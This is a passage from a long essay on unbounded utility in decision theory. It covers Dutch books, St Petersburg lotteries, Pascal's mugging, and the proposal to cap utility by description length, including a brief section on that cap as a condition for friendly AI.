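This contradiction needs only what Christiano calls weak dominance, which says that if every gamble in a list is better than some fixed outcome, then a random choice among them is also better than that outcome, and likewise for worse. In a third version, each outcome is exactly twice as important as the last, so the outcomes are one person saved, two deaths, four people saved, eight deaths, and so on. The pairs in the first grouping are then all neutral. In the second grouping, flip 1 is good and all the later pairs are neutral. The gamble should therefore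 be both neutral and good.

Christiano thinks the easiest response is to give up unbounded utility, but he recognises that people may be unable to if it reflects how they feel about extreme outcomes. A person could instead reject dominance and treat all infinitely good gambles as incomparable. She would then not prefer such a gamble to become one that also paid her an extra dollar in every possible world. If she ignores small probabilities, she violates dominance even for finite mixtures, because combining gambles can push a chance below the threshold at which she ignores it. For someone committed to unbounded utility, Christiano originally preferred the more drastic option of no longer describing uncertainty with probabilities and basing preferences on something else. In a later addition to the post, he was more sympathetic to abandoning dominance.

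### A set of bets that loses for certain

A Dutch book is a set of bets, each acceptable to an agent, that together guarantee a loss. In 1999 the philosopher Vann McGee published one against agents with unbounded utility. His argument has four premises:

1. The agent accepts any bet with a positive expected utility.
2. Its utility function has no upper limit.
3. It gives a positive probability to infinitely many possibilities, such as the number of times a coin might be tossed before it lands tails.
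4. If it should accept each bet on its own, it should accept all of them together.

As Yudkowsky notes in *Trust in Bayes*, utility needn't be proportional to anything, and no single outcome has to be infinitely valuable. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, give a version in which dollars stand for units of utility. A stranger will toss a coin until it lands tails, and he offers these bets and infinitely many more like them:

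| Bet | Loses | Wins | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 if tails never comes | $3 if tails first comes on toss 1 | $1.50 |
| 2 | $4 if on toss 1 | $9 if on toss 2 | 25 cents |
| 3 | $10 if on toss 2 | $21 if on toss 3 | 12.5 cents |
| 4 | $22 if on toss 3 | $45 if on toss 4 | 6.25 cents |

Each bet is favourable, but together they always lose the agent a dollar. If tails first comes up on toss 3, for example, the agent wins $21 on bet 3, loses $22 on bet 4, and neither wins nor loses on the others.

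The bets' expected gains add up to $2, but the whole set is worth −$1. After ten bets the agent's prospects are still good, because it has a 1-in-1,024 chance of winning $3,069 and will probably lose only a dollar. Bet 11 cancels that win and replaces it with a possible win of $6,141 on the next toss. Each further bet postpones the large win again, so an agent that accepts them all can't win on any toss. A commenter on *Trust in Bayes* attributes this to a difference between the expectation of an infinite sum and the sum of the expectations. A bound on utility prevents the mismatch because the winnings can't keep doubling.

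Arntzenius and his co-authors reject the fourth premise. In one of their examples, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces. Eve may take any number of them, but God will expel her from the Garden if she takes infinitely many. For each piece, she is better off taking it, whatever she does with the others. But if she takes them all, she is expelled. Her utility can be bounded, since there is only one apple, yet choices that are each good for her still lead to a bad result together.

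When the agent decides about all the bets at once, its options are complete lists of bets. Accepting the first ten is better than accepting none, but accepting all of them is worse than accepting none. No list is best, because adding one more bet to any finite list improves it, but nothing forces the agent to accept the losing list that contains every bet.

If the bets come one after another, the agent needs a way to bind itself, such as committing at the start to take the first million and then stop. An agent that can't do this, and whose present choice has no influence on its later ones, should accept every bet and will lose. Arntzenius and colleagues consider this bad luck rather than irrationality. The binding also has to be completely reliable. Even an independent 1-in-10-million chance of a lapse at each later step would almost surely produce infinitely many lapses, a point they credit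 to Jamie Dreier in a footnote.

They apply the same defence to a case with only two choices. Two lottery tickets, A and B, have infinite expected values. If either is worth more than the lowest prize, $1, the other has a 3/7 chance of being worth double that amount and a 4/7 chance of being worth half. An agent learns that A is worth $4. Swapping it for B gains 57 cents on average, so paying a cent to swap seems sensible. The experimenter then makes the agent forget A's value and reveals that B is worth $8. Swapping back now gains $1.14 on average, so the agent pays another cent. It ends up with its original ticket and two cents poorer, a loss that can't be blamed on infinitely many choices.

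### Trading one ticket for another

Russell and Isaacs give another example involving Lin, who has won the auction and holds ticket A. Someone in Long Beach offers to trade her $100 and ticket B, which is for a separate St Petersburg gamble with the same prizes. The round trip costs $50, so the trade would leave her $50 ahead, and she goes. Just before trading, she learns that B's first heads came on the fourth flip, which makes it worth $16. Ticket A is worth more to her than $116, or any other finite sum, so she goes home without trading. She has lost $50, and would have lost it whatever B had turned out to be worth.

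If Lin predicted that she would change her mind, she would stay at home. But in some variants, foresight costs her money. Suppose the trader is coming to her house and will tell her what ticket A is worth before offering B, this time for a $100 fee. Lin knows that she will then want to trade, whatever she hears, but she now thinks the trade would be a bad deal. So she pays $50 to avoid the meeting, although she could have met the trader and kept her ticket without paying anything.

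Lin violates what Russell and Isaacs call the Countable Sure Thing Principle. Suppose a question has countably many possible answers, each with positive probability. If one option is at least as good as another given every answer, and better given some answer, the principle requires it to be better overall. Lin prefers B given any result for A, and A given any result for B, so the principle would require her to prefer each to the other, which is impossible.

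The reply to McGee does little to help Lin. Eve had no best option, so she could hardly avoid choosing something worse than an alternative. Lin could have stayed at home, and no alternative beats that in the same way. Her defender can still insist that each of her decisions was rational when she made it. But people who violate the ordinary sure-thing principle, with finitely many answers, and lose money in a similar way can use the same defense. Anyone who accepts it loses one of the main arguments for expected utility theory in ordinary cases, which is a lot to give up to defend Lin's preferences.

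Russell and Isaacs's principle rules out an infinite sequence of gambles, each at least twice as good as the last relative to the same baseline. It allows infinite differences in value, and they give up the Archimedean axiom rather than conclude that utility must be an ordinary bounded number. In their example, Maggie might go to the aquarium, go to the park, or stay at home. She prefers any chance of the aquarium, however small, to the park for certain, and uses the chance of the park only to break ties. She has no utility function with ordinary numbers, but she avoids Lin's difficulties.

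Russell (2020), in *Non-Archimedean Preferences Over Countable Lotteries*, proves that preferences of this kind can always be represented by sequences of bounded numbers, compared like words in a dictionary, with the first entry taking priority. There can be several levels of importance, but not an endless series in which each level is higher than the last. A utility function that counts lives is still ruled out, because the principle forbids sequences such as 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on.

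### The case for unbounded utility

Some unbounded preferences look perfectly sensible. Arntzenius and colleagues describe a Methuselah who, for any chance above zero, would prefer that chance of some sufficiently long extension of his life to a dollar for certain. If the chance is one in a billion, the extra years must be worth more than a billion times as much to him as the dollar. Since the chance can be as small as one likes, his utility has no upper limit. McGee himself, despite his Dutch book, thought it unreasonable to demand a bound. With one, he argued, there must be some date so remote that a person should give up a thousand years of happiness starting then for a Snickers bar today. (This assumes that the Snickers bar always adds the same amount of utility.)

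Russell and Isaacs feel the force of these examples, especially when other people's lives are at stake, and they end their paper unsure what to think. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists infinite or unbounded value as one of four major challenges to expected utility theory, which suggests that the theory, rather than Methuselah, could be at fault.

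Tarsney (2018), in *Exceeding Expectations*, proposes to replace expectations with stochastic dominance. One gamble stochastically dominates another if, for every level of value, its chance of reaching that level is at least as high, and for some level it is higher. Lin's ticket dominates the spoiled ticket by this test, which doesn't require an infinite sum. The test alone does not settle many ordinary choices, but Tarsney argues that with enough background uncertainty about how valuable the world is, it recovers most of the plausible recommendations of expected utility theory.

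There is a problem here too. Suppose ticket Y depends on an extra coin. It pays $2 on heads and double whatever Lin's ticket pays on tails. Ticket Z does the same with heads and tails exchanged. Y and Z each pay $2 with probability 1/2, $4 with probability 1/4 and so on, just like Lin's ticket. But together they always pay $2 more than two copies of Lin's ticket. If exchanging one copy for Y is neutral, and so is exchanging the other for Z, two neutral exchanges produce a sure gain of $2. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, in *When coherent preferences may not preserve indifference between equivalent random variables*, conclude that with unbounded utilities a coherent agent can't always be indifferent between gambles that offer the same prizes with the same probabilities. A follower of Tarsney would more naturally keep the indifference and deny that the value of both exchanges together is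 the sum of their separate values.

Zachary Goodsell, whose dissertation is *Unbounded Utility* (2023), takes puzzles like these as a reason to re-examine the basic principles that connect probability with value. His *Decision theory unbound* (2024) aims to show that unbounded utility in ethics is compatible with a desirable decision theory. Such a theory cannot both rank the St Petersburg ticket above each of its prizes and keep the Countable Sure Thing Principle, because the principle would then imply that the ticket is better than itself.

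A more modest defence is to rank only gambles with finite expectations. A commenter on Christiano's post suggested that unbounded utility is fine as long as extreme outcomes are improbable enough. A mixture of two gambles with finite expectations also has a finite expectation. If the sum of probability times absolute utility is finite for every gamble the agent considers, Christiano's dominance rule holds among them as well. McGee's bets remain a problem, since each has a finite expectation, but the agent can answer them with the reply about complete lists.

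Others would go further and allow only gambles with finitely many possible outcomes. Christiano doubts that this restriction keeps the spirit of unbounded utility. A person might face infinitely many possible decisions, each with finitely many possible outcomes. Her parents' choices in raising her affect all of those decisions, so the parents seem to face infinitely many possible outcomes.

### What the universal prior adds

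The modest defence works only for some probability assignments, and the universal prior isn't one of them. A comment on Christiano's post explains that, for any unbounded computable utility function, the universal prior gives a reasonable probability to a St Petersburg gamble with payoffs in that function's units. A short program can produce such a gamble by picking a target at random and then running the search described earlier.

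Suppose the agent is choosing between tea and coffee. Either choice includes a small chance of such a gamble, and even that chance is worth more than any finite amount. If utility has a lower limit, choosing tea is therefore worth more than any world it could lead to, and so is choosing coffee. The agent would be disappointed to learn which world it was in, whatever the answer. If utility is unbounded in both directions, the agent is like the person whose coin saves and kills in turn, and the value of choosing tea depends on how one groups the possibilities.

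In a comment on Yudkowsky's original post, Neel Krishnaswami drew a similar conclusion from McGee's argument, that anyone who adopts Solomonoff's method has already accepted infinitely many possible states of the world. Lin could have stayed out of the auction, but an agent with the universal prior holds a ticket whatever it does. To get rid of it, the agent would have to assign lower probabilities to worlds with very high utility or keep utility from growing so quickly with the length of a world's description.

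## The proposal that value may grow only as fast as description length

A fixed bound is the simplest way to keep utility from growing too quickly. In a 2007 comment on *Pascal's Mugging*, a reader who signed as "g" suggested a weaker restriction, under which utility can rise forever as long as the utility of a world grows no faster than the length of its shortest description. The writer komponisto had much the same idea in 2010 and set it out in *A Thought on Pascal's Mugging* after finding g's comment.

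komponisto was looking for an answer to a harder version of the threat. Michael Vassar had suggested counting any number of identical lives as one life, and the stranger can't kill 3^^^^3 people who are all different. But Nick Tarleton, who passed on the suggestion, pointed out that the stranger could instead threaten 3^^^^3 units of disutility according to the passer-by's own utility function. No rule about counting people affects that threat. The October 2025 post *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* runs into the same difficulty. Its writer cares less than proportionally about additional humans, and so finds the stranger's number uninteresting, but admits that the threat comes back once he states it in units of utility.

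komponisto's reply was that the number 3^^^^3 has a short description, but a world containing 3^^^^3 units of disutility should not. Stated exactly, this is the linear cap: there is a constant c such that, for every world x,

|U(x)| ≤ c × K(x)

A utility function breaks this rule exactly when it outgrows description length in the sense defined at the start. The rule uses the absolute value of utility because the stranger may threaten harm or promise a benefit. As an example of a promise, one commenter described a philanthropist who offers a choice between a five-dollar bill and 3^^^^3 units of utility.

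JGWeissman introduced the constant c in reply to a commenter called ata, who had objected that bits and units of utility have nothing in common. JGWeissman suggested that utility should be at most some constant times K, so that a change in the scale of utility changes only the constant.

The cap rules out nothing about any finite list of worlds, because the constant c is free and some value of it is large enough for all of them. The blogger Scott Alexander asked about a stranger who threatens to destroy the universe, supposing it had 50 quadrillion inhabitants and another billion generations to come, or 50 septillion lives in all. komponisto replied that the proposal was meant to explain why refusing is obviously right for numbers like 3^^^^3, and that the right answer to this smaller threat may not be obvious.

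g's version had a qualification that komponisto's lacks: the shortest description is relative to the agent's own limited reasoning. If that means the agent can only use programs it could actually run, 3^^^^3 no longer has a short description, and the cap would allow 3^^^^3 deaths an enormous disutility. The stranger would then fail only if the prior used the same restricted measure of length. With the ordinary universal prior, the threat would work again.

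### What the cap does to the threat

Suppose it takes 10,000 bits to describe a world in which the stranger has his powers and uses them to kill 3^^^^3 people. The linear cap limits the disutility of that world to 10,000c, however many people die in it. The world's prior probability is about 2^−10,000, or 5 × 10^−3011, so it contributes at most about 5 × 10^−3007 c to the calculation. The passer-by therefore keeps her five dollars unless they are worth less than that.

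Tarleton's version fails for a different reason. A world with a disutility of 3^^^^3 × c would need a description at least 3^^^^3 bits long, so its prior would be about 2^−(3^^^^3) or less. In general, a world worth N × c contributes at most about N × 2^−N × c, which is below a millionth of c when N is 25. Komponisto thought that the puzzle came from confusing the stranger's phrase "3^^^^3 units of disutility" with a description of a world. On this view, the utility function takes low-level descriptions of the world as input, and a remark about disutility is hardly any evidence that such a world exists.

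A commenter called Manfred protested that awful things are much easier to communicate than to do. But komponisto replied that the difference is negligible at this scale, because even specifying the act would take around 3^^^^3 bits. Wei Dai objected that a short program could find the world by searching for one that a given brain rates at −3^^^^3, but he withdrew the objection because it assumes that the brain can compute its own utilities.

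Another commenter thought the stranger could still win. If there is any chance that he can produce arbitrary amounts of utility, that chance is a fixed number, and he only has to offer enough utility to make up for how small it is. komponisto denied that the chance is fixed, arguing that the probability that the stranger can produce more than N units falls as N rises, so the probability that he can produce every amount is zero.

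This reply was right about the fixed chance but left open how quickly the probability has to fall. The commenter Sewing-Machine suggested it was enough for x units of utility to require at least f(x) bits of description, for any f that rises without limit. This condition is too weak. If f(x) is log log x, a world worth x can have a prior of 1/log x, so it contributes x/log x to the expected utility, and the stranger can increase that without limit by raising x. To prevent this for a single world, f(x) has to be at least log x, give or take a constant. The linear cap is far stricter, since it makes f(x) proportional to x.

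### The slide to a looser cap

The thread didn't keep to the stricter requirement. A commenter called jsteinhardt tried to restate the proposal and asked whether utility should be at most some constant times 1/p, where p is the probability of the world. komponisto agreed, adding that p should be the prior. But 1/p is about 2^K(x), so this is the exponential cap:

|U(x)| ≤ c × 2^K(x)

The two caps are very far apart. The table takes c as the unit of utility.

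| Description length | Prior (about) | Most utility under the linear cap | Most utility under the exponential cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | 1 in 1,000 | 10 | about 1,000 |
| 100 bits | 8 × 10^−31 | 100 | 1.3 × 10^30 |
| 616 bits | 4 × 10^−186 | 616 | 2.7 × 10^185 |
| 3,322 bits | 10^−1000 | about 3,300 | 10^1000 |

Under the linear cap, the most that a world can contribute shrinks rapidly as its description gets longer. Under the exponential cap, it stays at about c. (Under either cap, infinitely many terms could still add up to infinity, even if each is small.)

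The two caps lead to different results as soon as the agent learns anything. Suppose that one stranger in a billion would make this threat in a world without magic, and that the stranger is certain to make it in the world where the threat is real. Hearing the threat then multiplies the probability that it is real by up to a billion. Under the linear cap, the passer-by can ignore this increase, because a billion times 5 × 10^−3007 is still next to nothing. Under the exponential cap, the threat may now be worth a billion times c, and her decision depends on how that compares with five dollars. komponisto needed the further premise that a stranger who gives no details barely changes the probability.

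jsteinhardt built an objection on this weakness. Take a world with a prior of 10^−1000 and a utility of 10^750, which the exponential cap permits, and suppose that someone's arguments raise its probability to 10^−500. Its expected utility is now 10^250, and whoever made the arguments can ask for almost any sum of money. jsteinhardt could think of nothing so bad that it would be worth five dollars to remove a 10^−500 chance of it. If that is right, nothing is more than 10^500 times as bad as losing five dollars, so disutility has a fixed limit, and the cap is the wrong cure.

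komponisto was willing to pay. Raising a probability by a factor of 10^500 takes so much work that the money would be well earned. jsteinhardt answered that the factor is only 1,661 bits of evidence, and that the universe might supply most of it for nothing. But another 1,661 bits would take the probability from 10^−500 to even odds, as komponisto pointed out, so anyone who calls the first step small has to call the second one small too. komponisto didn't claim to know whether any outcome is worth 10^750, and saw no reason to rule it out merely because someone else found the consequences odd.

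This exchange would have been unnecessary under the original proposal's linear cap, which avoids the difficulty komponisto took on by accepting jsteinhardt's formula. Under the linear cap, a world with a prior of 10^−1000 can be worth at most about 3,300c, so at a probability of 10^−500 it would add at most about 3 × 10^−497 c to expected value. A world worth 10^750 c would need at least 10^750 bits of description. Since evidence can multiply a probability by at most one over the evidence's own prior probability, an agent would need roughly 10^750 bits of evidence to raise such a world's probability to 10^−500, and the known universe has only about 10^80 atoms.

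### Wei Dai's button

Wei Dai's second objection was to the linear version. Suppose a stranger tells you that a simulation elsewhere contains 3^^^^3 identical copies of a utopian planet and 3^^^^3 identical copies of one that is less utopian but still pretty good. If you press a button, X of the utopian planets turn into copies of the lesser one, where X is a random number with 10^100 digits. Dai asks how much you would pay to press the button, or to stop someone else from pressing it.

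Before anyone presses the button, the simulation can be described briefly, as two planets and a number with a short name. Afterwards, a description must also specify X, which has no pattern, so K rises by more than 10^100 bits. komponisto's post proposed that utility grow "only according to the complexity of the scenario". If that meant that more complexity brings more utility, pressing the button would be a huge improvement, even though it only makes planets worse.

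komponisto's answer was that utility is monotonic even though complexity isn't. A downgrade never makes things better, and X downgrades are less bad than 3^^^3 downgrades would be. Description length only sets a ceiling: a world with utility N must have a complexity of at least N, at least for large N. The answer removes the absurd result, but it turns the proposal into something different. K no longer measures how valuable a world is, and the actual values have to come from somewhere else and fit under the ceiling.

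### How slowly a capped value must rise

Fitting under the ceiling is harder than it looks, because the ceiling goes up and down while value may only go up. Let v(N) be the value of a world with N copies of a good planet. Describing that world takes at most K(N) + D bits, where D covers one planet and the instruction to copy it, so the linear cap requires

v(N) ≤ c × (K(N) + D)

For Wei Dai's X, this allows a value of more than 10^100 c. But X is far smaller than 3^^^3, which the 616-bit Python program given earlier prints. A world with 3^^^3 planets can therefore be worth at most c × (616 + D). Since value never falls as planets are added, a world with X planets can't be worth more than that either.

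The same reasoning applies below every large number with a short name. In terms of the busy beaver function, v(N) can't exceed c × (n + D) until N passes BB(n). Raising this limit by c requires increasing the number of planets from BB(n) to BB(n + 1).

As a result, v grows more slowly than every computable function that rises without limit. Take any such function h that never falls, such as the number of times one must take the logarithm of N to bring it below 1. (If h isn't a whole number, round it down.) The proof has three steps:

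1. Let k be h(N). A program with k written into it searches for the first number M at which h is greater than k. Because h never falls, M is greater than N.
2. As with the search for valuable worlds, K(M) is therefore at most 2 log k plus a constant.
3. Value never falls, so v(N) ≤ v(M) ≤ c × (2 log h(N) + C), where C covers everything of fixed length, including the planet.

For large enough N, the right-hand side is far smaller than h(N). Since h was arbitrary, v grows more slowly than the logarithm, the logarithm of the logarithm, and any even slower function that a program can compute.

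*Kolmogorov Complexity in perspective. Part I* (2010) credits Kolmogorov with the underlying theorem that no unbounded computable function stays below K, even one defined for only some inputs. *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* considers the largest function that stays below K and never decreases, which goes to infinity, but "incredibly slowly". So komponisto's utility function need not be bounded, although for copies of a planet it is about as close to bounded as an unbounded function can be.

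Value can still grow in proportion to the number of planets while that number is small, because the limit on value includes D. If one planet takes 10^40 bits to describe, v can count every planet as worth c until there are about 10^40 of them. But if it does, going from 10^40 planets to 3^^^^3 can add only 616c, which is less than the value of the first thousand planets. This also answers Wei Dai's question about the button. All 3^^^^3 utopian planets together are worth at most c × (616 + D), so on average each is worth at most that amount divided by 3^^^^3. At that rate, even X downgrades would lose almost no value.

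The exponential cap leads to the same kind of curve, but a higher one. Going from one planet to 3^^^^3 could then multiply the ceiling by up to about 2^616, or 10^185. But value would still fall behind every computable function that rises without limit, because the ceiling in step 3 becomes a constant times h(N) squared, and one can always start with a slower-growing h.

### The charge of scope insensitivity

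g had thought it plausible that people's intuitive values already obey something like the cap. Killing 3^^^^^3 puppies, for example, "doesn't feel much worse" than killing 3^^^^3. Yudkowsky responded by awarding g a mock prize for scope insensitivity, the failure to care more when a problem gets bigger. Another reader, Stephen, gave the example of a person who would be horrified at killing one human but shrugs at wiping out humanity.

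Stephen agreed with the charge but doubted that scope insensitivity is always a mistake. If history repeated itself forever, every decision would have infinitely many consequences, but this wouldn't seem to change any decision's ethical weight. Stephen suggested that utility may belong to the information in a set of events. There are presumably far fewer than 3^^^^^3 different experiences a puppy can have while dying.

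g replied that both of them had misread the comment. It had described a feeling, without claiming that the two massacres are ethically equivalent, and had added that intuitive values often need a lot of adjustment before a rational being could endorse them. This is a fair defence of the comment. It doesn't help the cap, which applies to the adjusted values as well. The same 616-bit program prints either number of puppies after a change of one digit, so if value never improves as more of them die, both massacres have the same ceiling. Suppose the smaller has a disutility of 900c and the larger 1,000c. Someone with these values would rather take an 80% chance of the larger massacre than accept the smaller one for certain, though the larger kills incomparably more.

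So Yudkowsky's charge describes the cap accurately, at least for copies. It counts against the cap only if numbers this large ought to matter in proportion to their size. Someone who thinks that each death is as bad as the last, however many there are, can't accept either cap. But people who already think that further copies soon stop mattering give up little by accepting the linear cap, and c can be large enough that the flattening begins far beyond any number of deaths people have ever had to consider.

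### Mugging, scope insensitivity or wishful thinking

komponisto didn't deny the charge. When a commenter remarked that every unbounded utility function is probably open to hijacking by some extreme world, komponisto answered that one has to choose among three things: Pascal's mugging, scope insensitivity and wishful thinking.

All three concern the product of a world's utility and its probability. If the product grows without limit, the agent is open to mugging. An agent can prevent this by giving improbable worlds less utility. komponisto called this "bounding utility by improbability", a phrase that also describes the exponential cap, and identified it with scope insensitivity. The agent can instead give worlds less probability because so much is at stake in them, but this is wishful thinking. Yudkowsky had argued against it in 2007 with the example of the early nuclear physicists, who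 had to calculate whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere and could not skip the calculation on the grounds that so many deaths must be improbable.

The commenter wedrifid denied that the first option is a fault, arguing that if a utility function represents what someone wants, including her attitude to risk, she should be glad to spend everything on the extreme possibility. If she isn't glad, the function misdescribes what she wants, just as someone who says she likes carrots may turn out to like peaches. komponisto agreed. The reply fits the proposal well, because the proposal is meant to describe the utility functions people already have. The list also assumes that the agent maximises expected utility, so it leaves out alternatives such as Christiano's suggestion of basing preferences on something other than probabilities.

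komponisto's evidence that human values obey the cap was that people aren't inclined to give in to the stranger. JGWeissman doubted how much this shows. People's instincts serve their values well only in the kinds of situation that those instincts fit, and a threat from outside the simulation may not be one of them. There is a second weakness. A person might refuse because she has a bounded utility function, because she ignores very small probabilities, or because she thinks strangers who talk like this are lying. Refusal is evidence against the combination of unlimited stakes, an accommodating prior and strict expected-utility maximisation. It doesn't favour a limit tied to description length over the other explanations.

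### The cap as a condition on friendly AI

One commenter on komponisto's post inferred that an AI is unfriendly, meaning its goals conflict with human values, if its utility function can take values much larger than the complexity of its input. The commenter hoped this would rule out both Pascal's mugging and paperclip maximisers, hypothetical AIs whose only goal is to have as many paperclips as possible. The commenter also thought the criterion was simple enough to test on a piece of code.

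The condition excludes an AI whose utility is the number of paperclips, since a world with 3^^^3 paperclips has a short description. The commenter jimrandomh noted that the cap therefore can't protect such an AI from the mugger, because its utility depends only on how many paperclips there are, not on whether they are distinct. Manfred thought that the cap would only slow the growth of a paperclip maximiser's utility to the logarithm of the number of paperclips. Even the logarithm grows too fast, because K(N) can be far below log N. But an AI whose utility rose as slowly as v could meet the condition and still want nothing except paperclips. komponisto called this a "less pure" paperclip maximiser and accepted that it would be unfriendly, since the rule was meant to be necessary for friendliness but not sufficient.

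Whether the rule is necessary depends on human values. JGWeissman pointed out that if people's true utility function breaks the rule, an AI that maximises that function is not unfriendly for doing so. komponisto's only answer was that, according to the proposal, people's true utility function doesn't break the rule.

The test on code has its own problem. Every unbounded computable utility function breaks the cap, so a program that calculates utilities can pass only if its results are bounded, and no general method can determine this from the program's text. For functions that a programmer could write down, the proposed condition therefore amounts to requiring bounded utility, which g had hoped to avoid.

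## Whether the cap makes expected value finite

The linear cap keeps the contribution of each world with a long description small, but the expected value sums over infinitely many worlds. Under the universal prior, that sum can still be infinite because, as descriptions get longer, the number of worlds of each length grows almost as fast as each world's prior probability shrinks.

The natural test case is a utility function equal to K, which equals the linear cap with c = 1. De Blanc remarked in 2009 that this function has a finite expectation, but he gave no proof, and his assumptions allow many different priors.

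The remark is true for his example prior, which numbers all programs and gives program i a weight of 2^−i. The result of program i can be reconstructed from i, so it has a description of at most about 2 log i bits plus a constant. The sum of 2 log i × 2^−i over all i is about 1.5, so the expected description length is finite. This prior gives long programs far less weight than the universal prior does. If the programs are listed in order of length, the 10-bit programs start at number 1,024, so each has a weight of 2^−1,024 or less, whereas the universal prior gives a 10-bit program a weight of 2^−10.

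### Why the universal prior is different

A short derivation shows the failure for the universal prior. A program can contain a number n, followed by n arbitrary bits, and print those bits. Its length is K(n) + n + d, where d covers the copying instruction. Every n-bit string therefore has a prior of at least 2^−(K(n) + n + d). There are 2^n such strings, which cancels the factor of 2^−n, so together they have a prior of at least 2^−(K(n) + d).

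Fewer than 2^(n−1) programs are shorter than n − 1 bits, so at least half of the n-bit strings have a K of n − 1 or more. The n-bit strings therefore contribute at least this much to the expected value of K:

(n − 1)/2 × 2^−(K(n) + d)

If n is a large number with a short name, this is enormous. Take n = 2^k, which needs about 2 log k bits plus a constant. If everything of fixed length comes to 100 bits, the bounds are:

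| n | Total prior of the n-bit strings (at least about) | Contribution to expected K (at least about) |
|---|---|---|
| 2^10 | 7.9 × 10^−33 | 4.0 × 10^−30 |
| 2^100 | 7.9 × 10^−35 | 0.00005 |
| 2^115 | 6.0 × 10^−35 | 1.2 |
| 2^150 | 3.5 × 10^−35 | 2.5 × 10^10 |
| 2^200 | 2.0 × 10^−35 | 1.6 × 10^25 |

Strings of different lengths are different outcomes, so the calculation counts nothing twice, and the sum diverges even though no individual string contributes much. A typical string of length 2^115 contributes about 2^115 × 2^−(2^115), which is almost zero, as the cap implies.

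De Blanc's outcomes are infinite sequences of perceptions, but this makes little difference. An environment can output n arbitrary bits and then zeros forever, which changes the description length by at most about log n. So his remark is false for the universal prior.

The published version of this result concerns Shannon entropy, the average of log(1/p) over the outcomes of a distribution, where p is each outcome's probability. For the universal prior, log(1/p) equals K within a constant, so the entropy is finite exactly when the expected value of K is. Tadaki (2008) proved in *The Tsallis entropy and the Shannon entropy of a universal probability* that every universal prior has infinite entropy. Leuenberger (2025) says in *Infinite entropy of universal prior and its implications for our universe*, a post to a mailing list on algorithmic information theory, that the result is also an exercise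 in Li and Vitányi's textbook.

The linear cap guarantees a finite expected value for an agent that, instead of using a universal prior, is sure of a single computable probability distribution with finite entropy. Its expected K equals that entropy to within a constant, a theorem stated in *Information vs Dimension* (2024). But some simple distributions have infinite entropy. *Infinite Shannon entropy* (2012) gives examples on the whole numbers, such as probabilities proportional to 1/(n (ln n)^2).

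### Lowering the cap

The copying argument also works if the cap is lowered to log K, or to something that grows even more slowly. Let f be any computable function that increases without limit, and let utility be f(K(x)). For each j, a short program can find the first n for which f(n − 1) is at least 4^j. That n can be described in at most 2 log j bits plus a constant, so the n-bit strings contribute at least a constant times 4^j/j^2 to expected utility, which grows without limit as j increases.

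Tadaki reaches the same conclusion by a different route, which explains why no choice of f helps. A universal prior gives every outcome at least some fixed fraction of the probability that any rival prior gives it, provided a program can approximate the rival from below. Suppose the sum of f(K(x)) × 2^−K(x) were a finite number D. Dividing each term by D would then produce a rival prior. Its ratio to 2^−K(x) would be f(K(x))/D, which has no upper limit, so no fixed fraction would do. (Tadaki assumes that f(K) × 2^−K eventually stops rising as K grows, so that a program can approximate the rival from below. Slow functions like log K meet this condition.)

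His theorem also applies to any infinite set of outcomes that a program can list. Most strings may be gibberish, but if a program can list infinitely many that describe worlds, and those worlds have utility f(K), the expectation is still infinite.

Some unbounded functions of K have a finite expectation, but they grow very slowly. Since the priors of all outcomes add up to at most 1, for every j there is a length L_j such that outcomes with longer descriptions have a combined prior below 2^−j. A utility that rises by one unit at each L_j has an expectation of at most 1. By the result above, though, L_j must grow faster than any computable function.

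The commenter g wanted to measure descriptions relative to an agent's own limited reasoning. One way to do this is to count only programs that print x within a time limit, both in the utility function and in the prior. *Entropy Measures vs. Algorithmic Information* (2009) proves that such a prior also has infinite entropy. A program can copy out a string it contains in very little time, so the time limit doesn't exclude long random strings.

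### The stranger with a coin

komponisto's defence against the mugger was that a world worth N units must have a description of about N bits, which makes it too improbable to worry about. Suppose a different stranger doesn't name a world at all. He offers, for five dollars, to toss 3^^^3 coins and build whichever world the results select, from a list with one world for every possible sequence of results. The offer has a short description, but nearly every world it could lead to has a description about 3^^^3 bits long.

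The coins are essential because, according to *In Defense of Kolmogorov Complexity*, a short program can output a patternless string only by generating it randomly. The universal prior consists of deterministic programs, but a program can include the random bits. One participant in the discussion *Maybe there is some true randomness in the universe* gives the example of ten quantum coin tosses. Recording them takes ten bits, so each sequence gets a prior of 1/1,024, the same as if the coin were assumed to be random.

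Suppose that describing the stranger's powers and his offer takes 10,000 bits, and that the passer-by's utility is c × K. The stranger then needs fewer than 3^^^3 coins. With 10^3020 coins, at least half of the possible worlds have a K of 10^3020 − 1 or more. The combined prior of all the possible worlds is about 5 × 10^−3011, so the offer adds at least 2.5 billion c to the passer-by's expected utility. The original threat, with the same 10,000 bits, added at most 5 × 10^−3007 c.

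In the discussion of *A Thought on Pascal's Mugging*, komponisto argued, correctly, that the probability of the stranger producing more than N units falls as N rises. But under the universal prior it can fall as slowly as 2^−K(N), which is hardly any decrease when N has a short description. The earlier point about evidence fails in the same way. Singling out one world worth 10^750 c would take about 10^750 bits of evidence, but believing that some world of that value is coming takes far less, since an agent only has to believe in the coins.

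The closest thing to the coin-tossing offer in the 2010 thread is Wei Dai's button, which komponisto could answer by treating complexity as only a cap on value. The coin-tossing offer assumes the same cap and gives the passer-by a lottery over worlds whose values come close to it.

That answer still protects some people, because a utility function can obey the cap without coming anywhere near it. Take the person who values only the number of planets, with a value v(N) that never falls. It can't exceed c × (n + D) until N passes BB(n), so her expected utility depends on how probable such large numbers are. They turn out to be improbable enough:

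1. Add up the priors of all whole numbers, and write the first q binary digits of the total into a program.
2. The program approximates the priors from below until its running total reaches those q digits. All the numbers it hasn't yet reached have a combined prior below 2^−q.
3. It prints the largest number it has reached. The program is about q + 2 log q bits long, plus a constant, so that number is at most BB(q + 2 log q + C).

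The probability that N is above BB(q + 2 log q + C) is therefore less than 2^−q, while the cap on its value grows only about as fast as q, so the expected value of v is finite. The stranger with a coin is thus a problem for people whose values keep rising with the complexity of random results, but not for people who just count planets under the cap.

Aram Ebtekar, replying to Leuenberger, argued that expected values matter only when the law of large numbers applies, as with many independent samples. He would look instead at the probability of getting a high K. On this view, the infinite expectation needn't concern the passer-by, because she gets only one offer. But the original mugger also makes only one threat, so the same reasoning would remove the problem the cap was meant to solve.

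### Steeper weights

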